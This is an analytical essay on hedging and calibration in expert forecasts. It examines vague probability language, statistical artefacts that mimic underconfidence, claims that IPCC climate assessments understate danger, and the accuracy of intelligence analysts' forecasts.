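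Hedging burdens listeners even when it can be decoded, because decoding takes knowledge they often lack. To correct for a speaker's hedging, a listener needs a record of the speaker's past statements and their outcomes. Igoe and colleagues make this point about language models, whose calibration improves with a similar correction while their ranking of hypotheses stays the same. A patient with one letter from one dermatologist has no such record. The correction also works only while the speaker's habit stays constant. If an agency changes its threshold after each scandal, last year's correction will be wrong.

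A single value of a also works only if the speaker hedges equally on both sides of 50%. With a = 2, the formula turns The Weather Channel's old 20% chance of rain into 6%, close to the 5.5% that Bickel and Kim observed. But it would also turn the channel's 75% forecasts, which needed no correction, into 90%. A listener would need a separate correction for each part of the scale.

Even when a forecaster understates her confidence consistently, it can be impossible to work out what she believes if she compresses her forecasts too much. If she reports only whole percentages between 48% and 52%, she has five numbers for everything she might believe, and a careless one-point error changes her forecast as much as a large change in the evidence would.

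### What vague categories lose

Experts mostly hedge in words, which distinguish very different levels of confidence but not similar ones. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that the Bay of Pigs invasion would overthrow Fidel Castro at about 30%. They wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and he took this to mean that the odds were favorable.

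In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) estimated how much accuracy such wording loses. They took 888,328 numerical forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 questions about world politics, in a tournament sponsored by American intelligence between 2011 and 2015. They divided the probability scale into categories like those analysts use, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its category, and rescored the forecasts.

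The two-category scale represents phrases such as "we judge", which convey only that a claim is more likely true than false. The three-category scale represents low, moderate and high confidence, and the seven-category scale matches the official American scales of probability words. The table shows the average increase in the Brier score, which rises as accuracy falls.

| Categories | All forecasters | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters |
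|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 31.4% | 15.0% | 562.0% |
| Three | 11.8% | 5.9% | 236.1% |
| Seven, equally wide | 1.9% | 0.5% | 40.4% |
| Seven, official scale of 2015 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 6.1% |

*Superforecasters* are the top 2% of each year's participants. Their median loss was 142% with two categories and 55% with three. These losses look enormous partly because their original scores were so good. A forecaster who says 99% about an event that happens scores 0.0001. Rounding her forecast to 93%, the midpoint of the highest of seven equal categories, raises the score to about 0.005, fifty times worse but still small. The official scale does less damage because it reserves narrow categories for probabilities below 5% and above 95%.

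Most forecasters lose little accuracy when their forecasts are rounded into seven well-chosen categories, but they lose a good deal with only two or three. The best forecasters lose the most under every rounding scheme. Friedman and colleagues calculated that the average superforecaster could reliably distinguish about eleven levels of probability.

Vagueness can occasionally help. When Friedman and colleagues rounded only the forecasts at the two ends of the scale, into the highest and lowest of seven equal categories, accuracy on the median question improved by 0.5%. Rounding pulled these forecasts towards the middle, which probably helped because many participants were too sure of themselves at the extremes. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, studied three years of the same project and found that forecasters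 were overconfident by about 3%, especially when they were most confident.

The study is a limited measure of how much listeners lose when speakers hedge. Volunteers gave their forecasts as numbers, which the researchers later rounded, so nobody had to choose or interpret a word. Readers disagree about what words for probability mean, so real reports probably lose more information than the table shows. The forecasts also looked only 76 days ahead on average, and such fine distinctions may be less useful in forecasts that look several years ahead.

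### False signs of underconfidence

A forecasting record can look underconfident even when nobody has hedged, often because forecasts were averaged. Suppose two hydrologists begin with a 50% chance of a flood. One studies the rainfall and the other the snow in the mountains, and each independently arrives at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Someone who had both kinds of evidence would multiply the odds to get 16 to 1, or about 94%, but the average of the two forecasts is still 80%.

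In *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2014), Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar report a proof by Ranjan and Gneiting that averages of calibrated forecasts are necessarily too close to 50%. In their own model, the average tends to need a larger shift away from 50% the more the forecasters know between them and the less their information overlaps. They also mention a simpler cause. Someone who should say 97% has far more room to err downwards than upwards, so errors near the ends of the scale do not cancel out.

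Baron and colleagues (2014), whose work Moore and colleagues summarize, gave theoretical and empirical reasons for pushing averaged forecasts towards 0 or 100%. The forecasting project Moore and colleagues studied did this with its combined forecasts, even though its individual members were slightly overconfident. So a committee's report can be underconfident even if no member understated their confidence.

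Pushing averages outwards is not always right. Tammet and colleagues show that a plain average is correct when the forecasts answer different readings of an ambiguous question and only one reading applies. For example, if a question is equally likely to be about either of two rivers, and one has a 30% chance of flooding and the other 80%, the right answer is 55%.

Random error in individual judgments can also look like underconfidence, depending on how the researcher analyzes the data. Suppose a forecaster faces 300 storms, 100 each with a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of causing a flood. She sometimes misjudges a storm by one step. For the 90% storms, she says 90% for 80 of them and 50% for the other 20. For the 50% storms, she says 50% for 60, 90% for 20 and 10% for 20. For the 10% storms, she says 10% for 80 and 50% for 20.

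Two researchers can analyze the same flood forecasts and reach opposite conclusions about the forecaster. One, who knows the true chances, looks at the 100 storms with a 90% chance of flooding, finds that the forecaster's average forecast for them was 82%, and calls her underconfident. The other looks at the 100 storms for which she forecast 90%. Of these, 80 had a 90% chance and 20 had a 50% chance, so about 82 floods followed, and he calls her overconfident. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) reanalyzed three studies in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* and found that each could yield either result, depending on which of these two methods was used.

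*Surprisingly Rational* (2012) similarly uses random memory errors to explain why people's probability estimates tend to stay away from 0% and 100%. If someone recalls past storms but misremembers one in twenty, an outcome that followed 90% of them will seem to have followed 86%. Such estimates are too moderate, but faulty memory is enough to explain them, so they need not come from fear of blame.

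Random error usually makes a speaker look overconfident on a calibration curve, because the curve groups forecasts by the probability the speaker stated. An S-shaped curve, which indicates underconfidence, is therefore harder to dismiss as noise than underconfidence found by grouping forecasts by the true chances.

Easy questions can also make people look more underconfident than they are. In many experiments, people choose between two answers and rate their confidence from 50% to 100%. Someone who gets every question right can't look overconfident, and a single rating of 95% makes her look underconfident. Luck has a similar effect. Someone whose confidence and long-run accuracy are both 75% will seem five percentage points underconfident if she happens to get 80% of a quiz right.

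Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, tested how much of the apparent link between easy questions and underconfidence came from these two effects. In their own laboratory's data, each ten-point rise in the percentage of correct answers was associated with a shift of about six points towards underconfidence. After they corrected for both effects, the shift was about two points and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

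Their review also weakens some of the evidence for overconfidence. People were overconfident by an average of only one point in 35 samples with randomly drawn questions, compared with nine points in 95 samples where experimenters had picked the questions another way or hadn't specified how.

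## Climate science: do assessments understate the danger?

Climate projections take decades to check, but the IPCC has published them since 1990, so researchers can now compare several with what happened. Critics have long accused the IPCC of alarmism. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues proposed the opposite bias in *Climate change prediction* (2013) and called it "erring on the side of least drama". They argued that scientists demand stronger evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one, and so reach conclusions milder than their evidence supports.

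Scientists with this bias can be overconfident. Suppose a scientist is 90% sure that the sea will rise by between 20 and 60 cm, but her evidence supports a range of 20 to 120 cm. She has understated the danger by claiming to know more than she does.

### The record up to 2012

The best-known evidence for the hypothesis concerns sea level. In its 2001 report the IPCC projected an average rise of less than 2 mm a year, but the sea rose by 3.3 mm a year between 1993 and 2006. Arctic summer ice also shrank faster than in any of the models behind the 2007 report, and none of the IPCC's projections included the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost would release. Temperature is weaker evidence, because the warming of 0.33°C in the 16 years after 1990 was within the upper part of the range projected in 2001. The IPCC's conclusions on hurricanes were slightly more forceful than those of ten experts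 who reviewed the subject in 2010.

Brysse and colleagues took most of these comparisons from earlier reviews. Two of the most important reviews used much the same data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Brysse and colleagues also concede that the reviews covered only a small share of all climate projections.

A low projection does not by itself show that scientists were being cautious. Sea level projections were too low partly because Greenland and Antarctica lost ice faster than expected. A scientist who doesn't know about a process will leave it out even if she isn't trying to sound moderate.

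To explain why the errors run in one direction, Brysse and colleagues mainly suggest that scientists value restraint and dispassion, so a conclusion that stirs strong emotion feels unscientific to them. Statistical convention has a similar effect, because it sets a stricter limit on false positives than on missed effects. The researchers argue that a general fear of being wrong can't explain the pattern, because it would make scientists as wary of projecting too little as of projecting too much.

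They point to the debate over the dinosaurs' extinction to show that politics need not be involved. In the 1980s many paleontologists resisted the idea that a giant meteorite had wiped out the dinosaurs, although no industry had anything to lose from it. Dale Russell, who was involved in the debate, wrote that his colleagues preferred explanations that satisfied "the principle of minimum astonishment".

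Another suggested cause is that scientists fear being blamed for false alarms, so they require stronger evidence before giving a warning. The need for consensus may also matter, because authors who must agree on one text tend to leave out extreme outcomes and minority views. Brysse and colleagues suspect that the bias is stronger in groups than in individuals.

### NASA's Arctic ozone warning

In January 1992, NASA scientists found very high levels of chlorine monoxide in the Arctic stratosphere, a sign that severe ozone loss could follow once sunlight returned in spring. On February 3 the agency announced that an ozone hole like the one over Antarctica might open over the Arctic that year. The reactions that destroy ozone take place largely on cloud particles that form only in extreme cold. The late winter was warmer than expected, few of these particles formed, and no hole appeared.

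The conservative press was scathing. The *Washington Times* described the announcement as "the cry of the apocalyptic" and accused people at NASA of creating a panic for ideological reasons. A reporter for the *Wall Street Journal* called the episode another blow to the agency's credibility. Melvyn Shapiro, a scientist at another federal agency, implied that the work was "Chicken Little research". A NASA spokesman then said the agency would issue no further press release "until we have a complete story to tell".

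NASA had said only that a hole could form, which one mild winter does not disprove. The chemistry was sound, as the winter of 2010–11 showed. After an unusually long cold spell, Arctic ozone fell to its lowest recorded level, leaving a hole comparable to those of some Antarctic years.

The episode is good evidence that a false alarm can bring heavy blame, and that at least one agency responded by promising to wait for more evidence. Brysse and colleagues know of no comparable case in which environmentalists or the political left attacked scientists for not being dramatic enough. But the spokesman was talking about press releases, and the episode does not show that any later scientific assessment understated a risk.

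### The ice missing from the 2007 range

The West Antarctic ice sheet rests on bedrock well below sea level. If it disintegrated, it could raise the world's seas by three to six meters over centuries to millennia. In the decade before the IPCC's 2007 report, researchers saw parts of it changing much faster than their models had indicated.

The report could have dealt with this by using the existing models and explaining their flaws, setting out several rough estimates side by side, or presenting its total as a probable lower bound. Instead, it added up the expansion of warming seawater and the melting of mountain glaciers and ice-sheet surfaces, which could be calculated reasonably well. It then made a small adjustment, assuming that ice-sheet flow would stay roughly constant for the rest of the century. This gave a rise of 18 to 59 cm by 2100, with a caveat that the range left out rapid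 changes in ice flow.

Garner, Weiss and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution of 21st Century Sea-level Rise Projections*, collected projections from 74 studies and compared them with the IPCC's own:

| IPCC report | Projected rise this century | What the range covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 31–110 cm | Extremes across emissions scenarios |
| 1996 | 13–94 cm | Extremes across emissions scenarios |
| 2001 | 9–88 cm | Extremes across emissions scenarios |
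| 2007 | 18–59 cm | 5th to 95th percentile across scenarios |
| 2013 | 26–82 cm | "Likely" range, at least 66% probability |

The top of the range fell by 29 cm between 2001 and 2007. Garner and colleagues attribute the lower range mainly to the missing ice, so the drop did not mean that scientists had found reasons to expect a smaller rise. Many readers thought it did, and Hansen (2007) writes in *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* that numerous media reports described the predictions as "reduced".

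Several of the report's authors later told Jessica O'Reilly, who co-wrote the 2013 paper, that they had made the best judgment they could with the information they had. Richard Alley, a glaciologist and lead author, said at the time that they had resisted pressure to extrapolate because "we don't know enough to give an answer". Their critics, including Michael Oppenheimer, who went on to co-write the 2013 paper, thought the report gave too little weight to evidence from outside the models and made the likely rise look modest.

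The authors had no estimate for the missing ice that they trusted, so nothing in this account suggests that they believed one number and published another. But they knew that the omission probably made their total too low, and they noted that faster ice flow could greatly increase the rise. Even if scientists are entitled to withhold an estimate until the evidence is firm, calling the total a lower bound would have given a coastal planner more information than a caveat did. Garner and colleagues observe that the IPCC's caveats tend to disappear from the headline numbers.

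In 2013 the IPCC raised its projected range for sea-level rise, mainly because it now included faster changes in the ice sheets. It still left out a possible collapse of Antarctic ice that rests below sea level, which it thought could add several tenths of a meter.

The authors took a different approach in the next report, published in 2021. Clase's *New Study Unveils the Human and Scientific Dimensions of IPCC Sea Level* describes how O'Reilly and Oppenheimer followed the team that wrote the sea-level chapter. The two researchers attended all four meetings of the report's lead authors and conducted 71 interviews with the chapter's 18 lead authors. Their study centers on a graph the chapter team called "the curve". It shows the projections in which the team had high confidence and a worst case they considered unlikely, involving processes such as the collapse of tall ice cliffs.

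IPCC scientists disagreed strongly about the new research on Antarctica. O'Reilly says that in more traditional science everyone would have waited for the disagreement to settle, but the IPCC had deadlines. The scientists kept the worst case and put a graph of it in the summary that governments read. A group that needs consensus can therefore report an alarming possibility if its members don't have to agree that it is probable.

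### What scientists believe and what they publish

The strongest allegation in the 2013 paper comes from Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole. In a 2009 interview he said that for many of the IPCC's scenarios, scientists' best guesses "were actually worse than those in the report". He explained that assessments follow a "crying wolf principle" because people stop believing anyone who raises the alarm too often.

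If Shanklin was right, the scientists were insincere, and comparing projections with outcomes can't reveal that. But his remark, as Brysse and colleagues quote it, contains no figures and doesn't identify the scientists. Neil Harris, who contributed to the IPCC's second and third reports, made the milder claim that each report had underemphasized "the more extreme possibilities". Authors can do that and still report their best guess honestly. Ben Santer led the chapter of the 1995 assessment that attributed global warming to human activity, and Harris thought the fossil fuel industry's attacks on Santer had made later authors more cautious.

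A survey of individual experts is a better test because it asks them for their own views. Garner and colleagues cite one from 2014 in which most experts expected the sea to rise by more than the IPCC's 2013 "likely" range. But those experts had not necessarily written the IPCC report, so they may simply have disagreed with the people who did.

In 2007, Hansen, a climate scientist at NASA, had already described *scientific reticence* among his colleagues. He began with a court case in which a lawyer for car manufacturers challenged his claim that unchecked emissions would probably raise the sea by more than a meter this century, and asked him to name one glaciologist who publicly agreed. Hansen couldn't immediately think of one, although he had sensed deep concern in his conversations and emails with the relevant scientists.

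Hansen also recalled a conference in Amherst, Massachusetts, in the late 1980s, soon after he had told Congress that human-made warming had begun. Participants told a journalist that most of them would say in a secret ballot that the warming was probably there. They were bothered that Hansen was telling Congress "things that we are reluctant to say ourselves". This is more direct evidence than Shanklin's remark, because the participants were describing their own reluctance.

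Hansen blamed scientists' reticence on their incentives. In 1978 the glaciologist John Mercer warned that global warming could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet, and Hansen noticed that people gave more authority to the scientists who called this warning alarmist. He also believed that cautious scientists got research money more easily. After he published a paper in 1981 on the likely effects of burning fossil fuels, the US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his group and criticized parts of the paper. He admitted that such matters were subjective and that he could not prove that reticence existed.

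Reticence can also be too convenient an explanation, because anyone can use it to explain why his colleagues don't support him in public. Hansen thought it nearly certain that unchecked emissions would raise the sea by several meters within about a century. In his example, the ice sheets add 1 cm from 2005 to 2015 and the amount doubles each decade after that, for a total of about 5 meters by 2095. His figure for the first decade was about right. *Ice Sheet Loss from Greenland and Antarctica Track Worst-case IPCC AR5 Projections*, by Landrigan, Imdieke and Pearson, summarizes a study which found that the ice sheets added 12.3 mm between 2007 and 2017, in line with the most pessimistic projections in the 2013 report. But nearly nine tenths of Hansen's 5 meters would come in the last three decades, so an accurate first decade is very little evidence for the total.

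### One-sided criticism

A field could also come to understate a danger even if no scientist holds back. *Global warming estimates, media expectations, and the asymmetry of scientific challenge* (Freudenburg and Muselli, 2010) suggests that when critics attack only the alarming findings, reassuring ones are accepted more easily and the consensus gradually drifts toward reassurance.

Their model is a historical study of American public forests. The timber industry and the Forest Service supported research that justified heavy logging, and the industry hired skilled experts to challenge research that did not. Accepted estimates of how much logging the forests could sustain ended up more than twice as high as later work found credible.

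To test whether the same had happened in climate science, Freudenburg and Muselli compared new findings with the consensus of the time. They took their sample from four leading American newspapers because an earlier study had found that these papers exaggerated doubts about climate science. They reasoned that any bias in the sample should work against their hypothesis. They found 137 articles about new results from selected months of 1998 to 2002 and 2008. Of these, 117 reported that climate change or its effects were worse than scientists had thought, 15 that they were about as expected, and 5 that they were less bad.

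The striking ratio comes from newspaper coverage, which is a poor sample of science. A newspaper that quotes too many skeptics when it covers climate policy may still favor frightening discoveries on its science pages. Freudenburg and Muselli recognize that journals and reporters favor surprising results, which would explain why so few findings were "as expected". If reporters also prefer bad news to good, that could explain much of the imbalance between the other two groups.

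### Cautious words

Other researchers have looked for understatement in the IPCC's vocabulary. The IPCC uses two kinds of label for its findings. "Confidence", from very low to very high, reflects the strength of the evidence and the agreement among scientists. "Likelihood" gives a range of probability, such as 66–100% for "likely".

Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments*, counted 3,191 of these labels in the physical-science volume of the report published in 2013. The average confidence was medium. In the summary for policymakers, 59% of the confidence labels were medium or lower, and 58% of the likelihood labels were "likely" or "unlikely". The labels for the greatest certainty never made up more than 8% in any of the main parts they counted. The researchers called this tone "remarkably conservative", given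 how strongly scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. In a blog post about the study, ConservationBytes' *Even the IPCC undersells the climate emergency* (2019), they wrote that one would expect mostly extreme ratings from such agreement.

That expectation is mistaken, and most of the reasons are in the study itself. The IPCC allows authors to state established facts without a label, so the count omits the sentence saying it is certain that the world's surface has warmed since the late 19th century. With the surest findings left out, the counted statements look less certain than the report as a whole.

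There can also be many uncertain findings about a single well-established fact. The report states as a fact that the net effect of influences on the climate has been to add energy to it. It then rates ten contributors to that effect, six of them with only low or medium confidence. Scientists can be sure that the planet is gaining heat without being sure how much of that heat is due to changes in clouds.

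Authors also choose how wide a range to report. With the same beliefs about future warming, they could call a narrow range "likely" or a wider one "very likely". IPCC authors usually choose the narrow range, and they do this for different scenarios and models, which adds many "likely" labels even though the authors are no less certain.

A count of words can't measure calibration because it doesn't include outcomes. To show that the IPCC is underconfident, researchers would have to find that its "likely" statements prove true more often than its authors expected. That would be difficult because the official range for "likely" extends to 100%. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues suspect that political attacks are a major reason for the cautious tone, but their count can't show whether the caution comes from those attacks or from real doubt.

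Differing percentiles also complicate comparisons between the IPCC's projections and those of individual studies. Garner and colleagues found that most studies' upper estimates of sea-level rise under high emissions were above the IPCC's. They interpret this as a conservative bias but acknowledge that differing percentiles may explain part of it. The "likely" range in the 2013 report leaves out roughly the highest sixth of outcomes, whereas many studies report a 95th percentile. Two groups with identical beliefs could therefore publish quite different upper limits.

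Leaving out both ends of a range matters more when one end is longer, because a planner who sees only the central range won't know that the outcome is more likely to fall on that side. *Sea-level Rise by 2100 Could Exceed IPCC Projections Under High Emissions Scenarios* (Landrigan, Imdieke and Pearson) reports that several past and present IPCC authors think the sea is far more likely to rise above the projected range than to stay below it.

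Even an accurate label can mislead the public. The IPCC calls an outcome "unlikely" when its probability is below 33%, so the word might describe a 20% chance of an extreme rise in sea level. The psychologist Marie Juanchich tested how people understand the word in eight experiments with more than 4,000 UK residents. *Public trust in science undermined by UN risk language* (University of Essex, 2025) explains that people often say "unlikely" in conversation when they doubt or disagree with something. Participants who read it in a climate forecast tended to conclude that scientists were divided, whatever their politics or beliefs about climate change. The phrase "there is a small chance" drew their attention to reasons the event might happen and gave them more confidence in the prediction.

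This is a fault of communication, and it affects the same improbable but very damaging outcomes that worry Brysse and colleagues.

### Projections that were accurate or too high

The IPCC's first report, in 1990, projected more warming than occurred, and the sea rose by less than the report's median projection. Both results come from a 2008 comparison by the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. Brysse and colleagues mention them and describe such overestimates as less frequent than underestimates.

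The 2007 assessment contained a far more dramatic mistake. It said the Himalayan glaciers were "very likely" to melt completely by 2035, when the intended date was about three centuries away. The same assessment left out rapid ice loss, but fear of raising a false alarm evidently did not keep the glacier claim from being published.

The IPCC's 1996 sea-level projection has held up well. Torbjörn Törnqvist, Sönke Dangendorf and their co-authors compared it with three decades of satellite measurements. The projected rise was almost 8 cm over 30 years, and the sea rose by 9 cm, according to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*. But the projection underestimated the contribution from melting ice sheets by more than 2 cm. Since the total was only about 1 cm too low, the projected contributions from other sources must together have been more than 1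 cm too high.

The total was accurate enough to rely on, which is hard to reconcile with a general habit of playing down the danger. But the error about the ice sheets was in the direction that Brysse and colleagues would expect. The simplest explanation for that error is that scientists in 1996 knew little about how warm ocean water could destabilize Antarctic ice from below.

A projection of almost 8 cm in 30 years is about 2.6 mm a year, well above the less than 2 mm a year that Brysse and colleagues take from the 2001 report. Whether the IPCC appears to have understated sea-level rise therefore depends a good deal on which report one checks.

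Later comparisons are also mixed. Church and colleagues (2013) confirm that the sea rose faster in recent decades than the 2001 and 2007 reports projected. The average of the newer models they tested came within 20% of the observed rise, and within about 10% once they added the ice loss that satellites had measured since 1993. *A comparison between regional sea level projections* (2026) found that regional projections of the total rise were too high in some places and too low in others. Projections of the part of the change that comes from added water and ice tended to be too high.

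Together, the comparisons support a narrower claim than the 2013 paper's. Scientists repeatedly underestimated how quickly the ice sheets would lose mass, but they did not consistently underestimate climate change as a whole.

### Do policy summaries add drama?

Scientists who speak in public also have reasons to exaggerate. The climatologist Stephen Schneider described a "double ethical bind". As a scientist, he had to tell the whole truth, including every doubt and caveat. But he also wanted to help prevent a disaster, which meant winning public support through the media by offering frightening scenarios, making simple statements and saying little about doubts. He said each scientist must find a balance between being effective and being honest, and added, "I hope that means being both." Critics often quote the part about frightening scenarios as if he were recommending dishonesty.

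Some evidence suggests that the IPCC's best-known documents present climate change as more severe than its technical ones do. Each assessment has a Technical Summary, written for specialists, and a shorter Summary for Policymakers, which government representatives approve line by line. Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa (2026), in *Divergence in Climate Change Communication*, used language models to compare about 114,000 matched pairs of claims from all six assessments and from ten large American and British news outlets. The policy summaries emphasized the more severe end of what the technical summaries reported, and the news outlets did so even more. Both stayed within the IPCC's accepted ranges. The shift came mostly from emphasizing the larger numbers in a range, and to a lesser extent from dropping expressions of uncertainty.

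Pielke reports in *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?* that three language models scored each pair from −2 to +2, and all three sets of scores showed a small shift in the same direction. Between the technical and policy summaries, the shift averaged 4% to 13% of the maximum, depending on the assessment, or about 0.1 to 0.3 of a point on the five-point scale.

Pielke thinks these findings comprehensively refute the idea that climate scientists purposely play down their results, and he names both Hansen and Brysse and colleagues. But Galiani and colleagues compared one text with another, whereas most of the evidence in the 2013 paper comes from comparing projections with what happened. Suppose a technical summary projects a rise of 20 to 60 cm, the policy summary says "up to 60 cm", and the sea then rises by 80 cm. The policy summary would be more dramatic than its source but would still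 understate the danger.

Something like this may have happened in 2007. That year's assessment had the largest shift towards severity between the two summaries, yet its sea-level range left out rapid changes in ice flow. The scores cover all topics together, so they don't show how the policy summary treated sea level. But the authors had decided what to leave out before anyone chose which end of the range to emphasize. Pielke himself notes that the study measures only two of the seven steps between the first scenarios and the newspapers, and writing the chapters is not one of them.

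Pielke also attributes to Brysse and colleagues a claim they did not make. They describe the bias as unintended, and apart from Shanklin's remark, they offer little evidence that scientists deliberately concealed what they thought.

The new study weakens one part of their explanation. If fear of public attack made scientists tone down their conclusions, the effect should be strongest in the policy summaries, which politicians and journalists read, but these are slightly more severe than their sources. Governments help write the summaries, so the scientists may have been more cautious than the final text. Even so, anyone who blames fear of crying wolf has to explain why that fear doesn't show in the summaries. The study also undermines Freudenburg and Muselli's test, which assumed that newspapers would, if anything, underreport alarming findings.

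### The worst-case emissions claim

Brysse and colleagues also counted emissions as evidence, writing that in the decade before the 2008 financial crisis, carbon dioxide emissions had followed the IPCC's high-end scenarios, so that the scientists' worst case "has in fact been realized". Freudenburg and Muselli cite a United Nations review which found that emissions had grown faster since 2000 than in even the most fossil-fuel-intensive of the IPCC's scenarios from the late 1990s.

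But a few years of rapid growth can't confirm a scenario that runs to 2100, and Brysse and colleagues acknowledged the objection that the scenarios were not meant to be reliable in the short term. The claim was also a poor test of scientists' caution, because an emissions scenario describes what people might do. A rapid rise in coal burning does not show that climate scientists were too cautious about physics.

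Pielke now sees the opposite problem. He argues that researchers have relied far too much on RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5, a later generation of high-emissions scenarios that he considers implausible. Galiani and colleagues found that the choice of worst-case scenarios explained almost none of the shift in the summaries. Pielke replies that these scenarios had already widened the ranges in the technical summaries, the study's starting point.

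If he is right about the scenarios, research that treats them as the expected future exaggerates the danger, even where its physics is sound. The ice-sheet projections could still be wrong, because scientists can underestimate how fast ice responds to warming while assuming more warming than is likely.

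## Intelligence analysis: cautious reports and overconfident officials

Many intelligence forecasts come true or fail within a year, so they should be easier to check than climate projections. The main obstacle is that their wording often leaves it unclear what the analysts predicted.

### "Serious possibility" and "fair chance"

In March 1951 American analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellites "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent, who sat on the board that produced the estimate, said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from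 20% to 80%, a disagreement the vague phrase had hidden when they all agreed to the sentence.

Kent and a colleague drew up a table with five levels of likelihood. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take 6 points, and "probable" meant 75%, give or take 12. They reserved "possible", with no modifier, for important events whose odds nobody could estimate. Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", thought the precision was bogus. He conceded their point that many readers were poets too and would miss the exact meaning. A survey of analysts in Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions.

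Kent also thought that analysts hedged to protect themselves. He wrote that when an estimate was difficult, they looked, consciously or not, for a phrase that sounded definite but freed them from responsibility. One example was "serious possibility". Another was "apparently", which doesn't say to whom something is apparent. Kent made this admission as an insider, but he didn't try to measure how common defensive hedging was.

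He also described pressure from readers. Officials would not accept that something was impossible to estimate, and threatened to ask people who knew less. The analysts gave in and wrote that a trend would probably continue, "but only if" several conditions held, none of which they could assess. Such a sentence looks evasive, but it may have started as an honest "we don't know".

President Kennedy made the opposite mistake with the Joint Chiefs of Staff's judgment that the Bay of Pigs invasion had a "fair chance", by which they privately meant odds of only about 30%. The phrase came near the end of a memorandum full of warnings. The Chiefs called the invaders' personnel and supply plans "marginal at best" and wrote that ultimate success would depend on a sizeable popular uprising or substantial follow-on forces. They also admitted judging the invaders' fighting ability from second- and third-hand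 reports. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*, Kennedy and his closest advisers discussed the evaluation on February 8, 1961.

The memorandum gave no odds, so Kennedy could have understood every warning and still not known whether its authors expected the plan to work. The wording also let them point to the warnings if the invasion failed and to the "fair chance" if it succeeded, but that does not prove they chose it to protect themselves.

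### The record of fifteen Canadian analysts

The most detailed study of real intelligence forecasts comes from Canada, where the psychologist David Mandel worked with Alan Barnes, who ran the Middle East and Africa division of the government's strategic intelligence unit. Barnes had given his analysts a list of probability terms with numerical equivalents, such as 10% for "very unlikely" and 90% for "almost certain". The analysts recorded the numbers in internal drafts but left them out of the finished reports. Mandel wrote in Policy Options, a Canadian magazine, that the numbers helped analysts remember what the terms meant and later made it possible to score the forecasts.

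Mandel and Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 analysts made between March 2005 and December 2011, using outside experts' findings about what had happened. The forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and their average Brier score was 0.074. The forecasts explained 76% of the variance in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best political experts in an earlier study by Philip Tetlock.

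The analysts were also underconfident. Their signed confidence index was −0.076, so on average their forecasts were about eight percentage points too close to 50%. They were more underconfident on harder questions (median index −0.106) than on easier ones (−0.044), whereas people usually become overconfident as questions get harder. They were also more underconfident on questions that mattered more to policymakers (−0.071) than on those that mattered less (−0.044). Senior analysts were better than junior ones at telling what would happen from what would not, but they were no less underconfident.

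Mandel and Barnes then applied the recalibration formula with *a* set at 2.2, which reduced the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. They also tried a simpler correction using only the nine values on the division's own scale, and the gap fell to 4.6 points. This simpler correction turned 75% into 90%, but it also turned 90% into 100%, which would give a minister no reason to prepare for the forecast being wrong.

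They tested the correction on the same forecasts they used to choose the value of *a*, so it might do less well on new ones. They advise other agencies to study their own forecasts before adopting it. Policymakers who had already learned to treat the forecasts as more certain than stated would also need to know about the change, or they would correct the forecasts a second time.

The main analysis excluded about a third of the division's unconditional forecasts. About 16% had no number because they used words such as "could" or "might", which were too loose to translate into one. A fifth of the rest had no clear outcome, usually because the analyst had not defined the event precisely. One would expect to find the most defensive vagueness in these excluded forecasts. When the researchers counted every unnumbered forecast as 50%, the average Brier score rose only to 0.097. The division's accuracy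 therefore didn't depend on leaving those forecasts out, but the check doesn't show why the analysts chose such loose words.

### A norm of caution or fear of blame

Mandel and Barnes think the analysts they studied followed a professional norm of being informative without overstating. Their main evidence is that few forecasts fell between 40% and 60%. They argue that analysts who cared only about playing safe would have clustered in that range. They also think a norm of caution explains why the analysts were more underconfident on difficult and important questions.

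The shortage of forecasts near 50% is good evidence against blanket hedging, but weaker evidence against fear of blame. A forecaster who says 75% when she believes 90%, because she is blamed most for confident mistakes, avoids the middle of the scale too. The shortage may also be smaller if the 372 unnumbered forecasts are counted, since Mandel and Barnes themselves assume that readers will take "could" and "might" to mean about 50%.

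The effect of importance fits both explanations, because a mistake on an important question brings more blame and does more harm. Mandel and Barnes treat the explanations as compatible. They suggest that the norm may come from accountability, since analysts have to defend their assessments to managers and skeptical officials. An analyst trained under those conditions might be cautious out of habit, without fearing anyone.

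Fear of being blamed for missing a threat does not explain the Canadian forecasts well. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, a commentary on the Canadian study, point out that failing to predict a big event usually brings more blame than predicting one that never happens. If this had driven the forecasts, their probabilities should have been too high overall. But the average forecast was within one percentage point of the share of events that happened, and the analysts' probabilities were too close to 50%, both above and below it. That looks more like fear of being confidently wrong than fear of missing a threat. However, some forecasts predicted that something would *not* happen, so a bias towards warnings could have partly canceled out.

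The division's scale may have added to the underconfidence because it had no value between 90% and 100%. An analyst who was 97% sure and sensibly refused to claim certainty had to say 90%. This could explain much of the small gap on easier questions but less plausibly the larger gap on harder ones.

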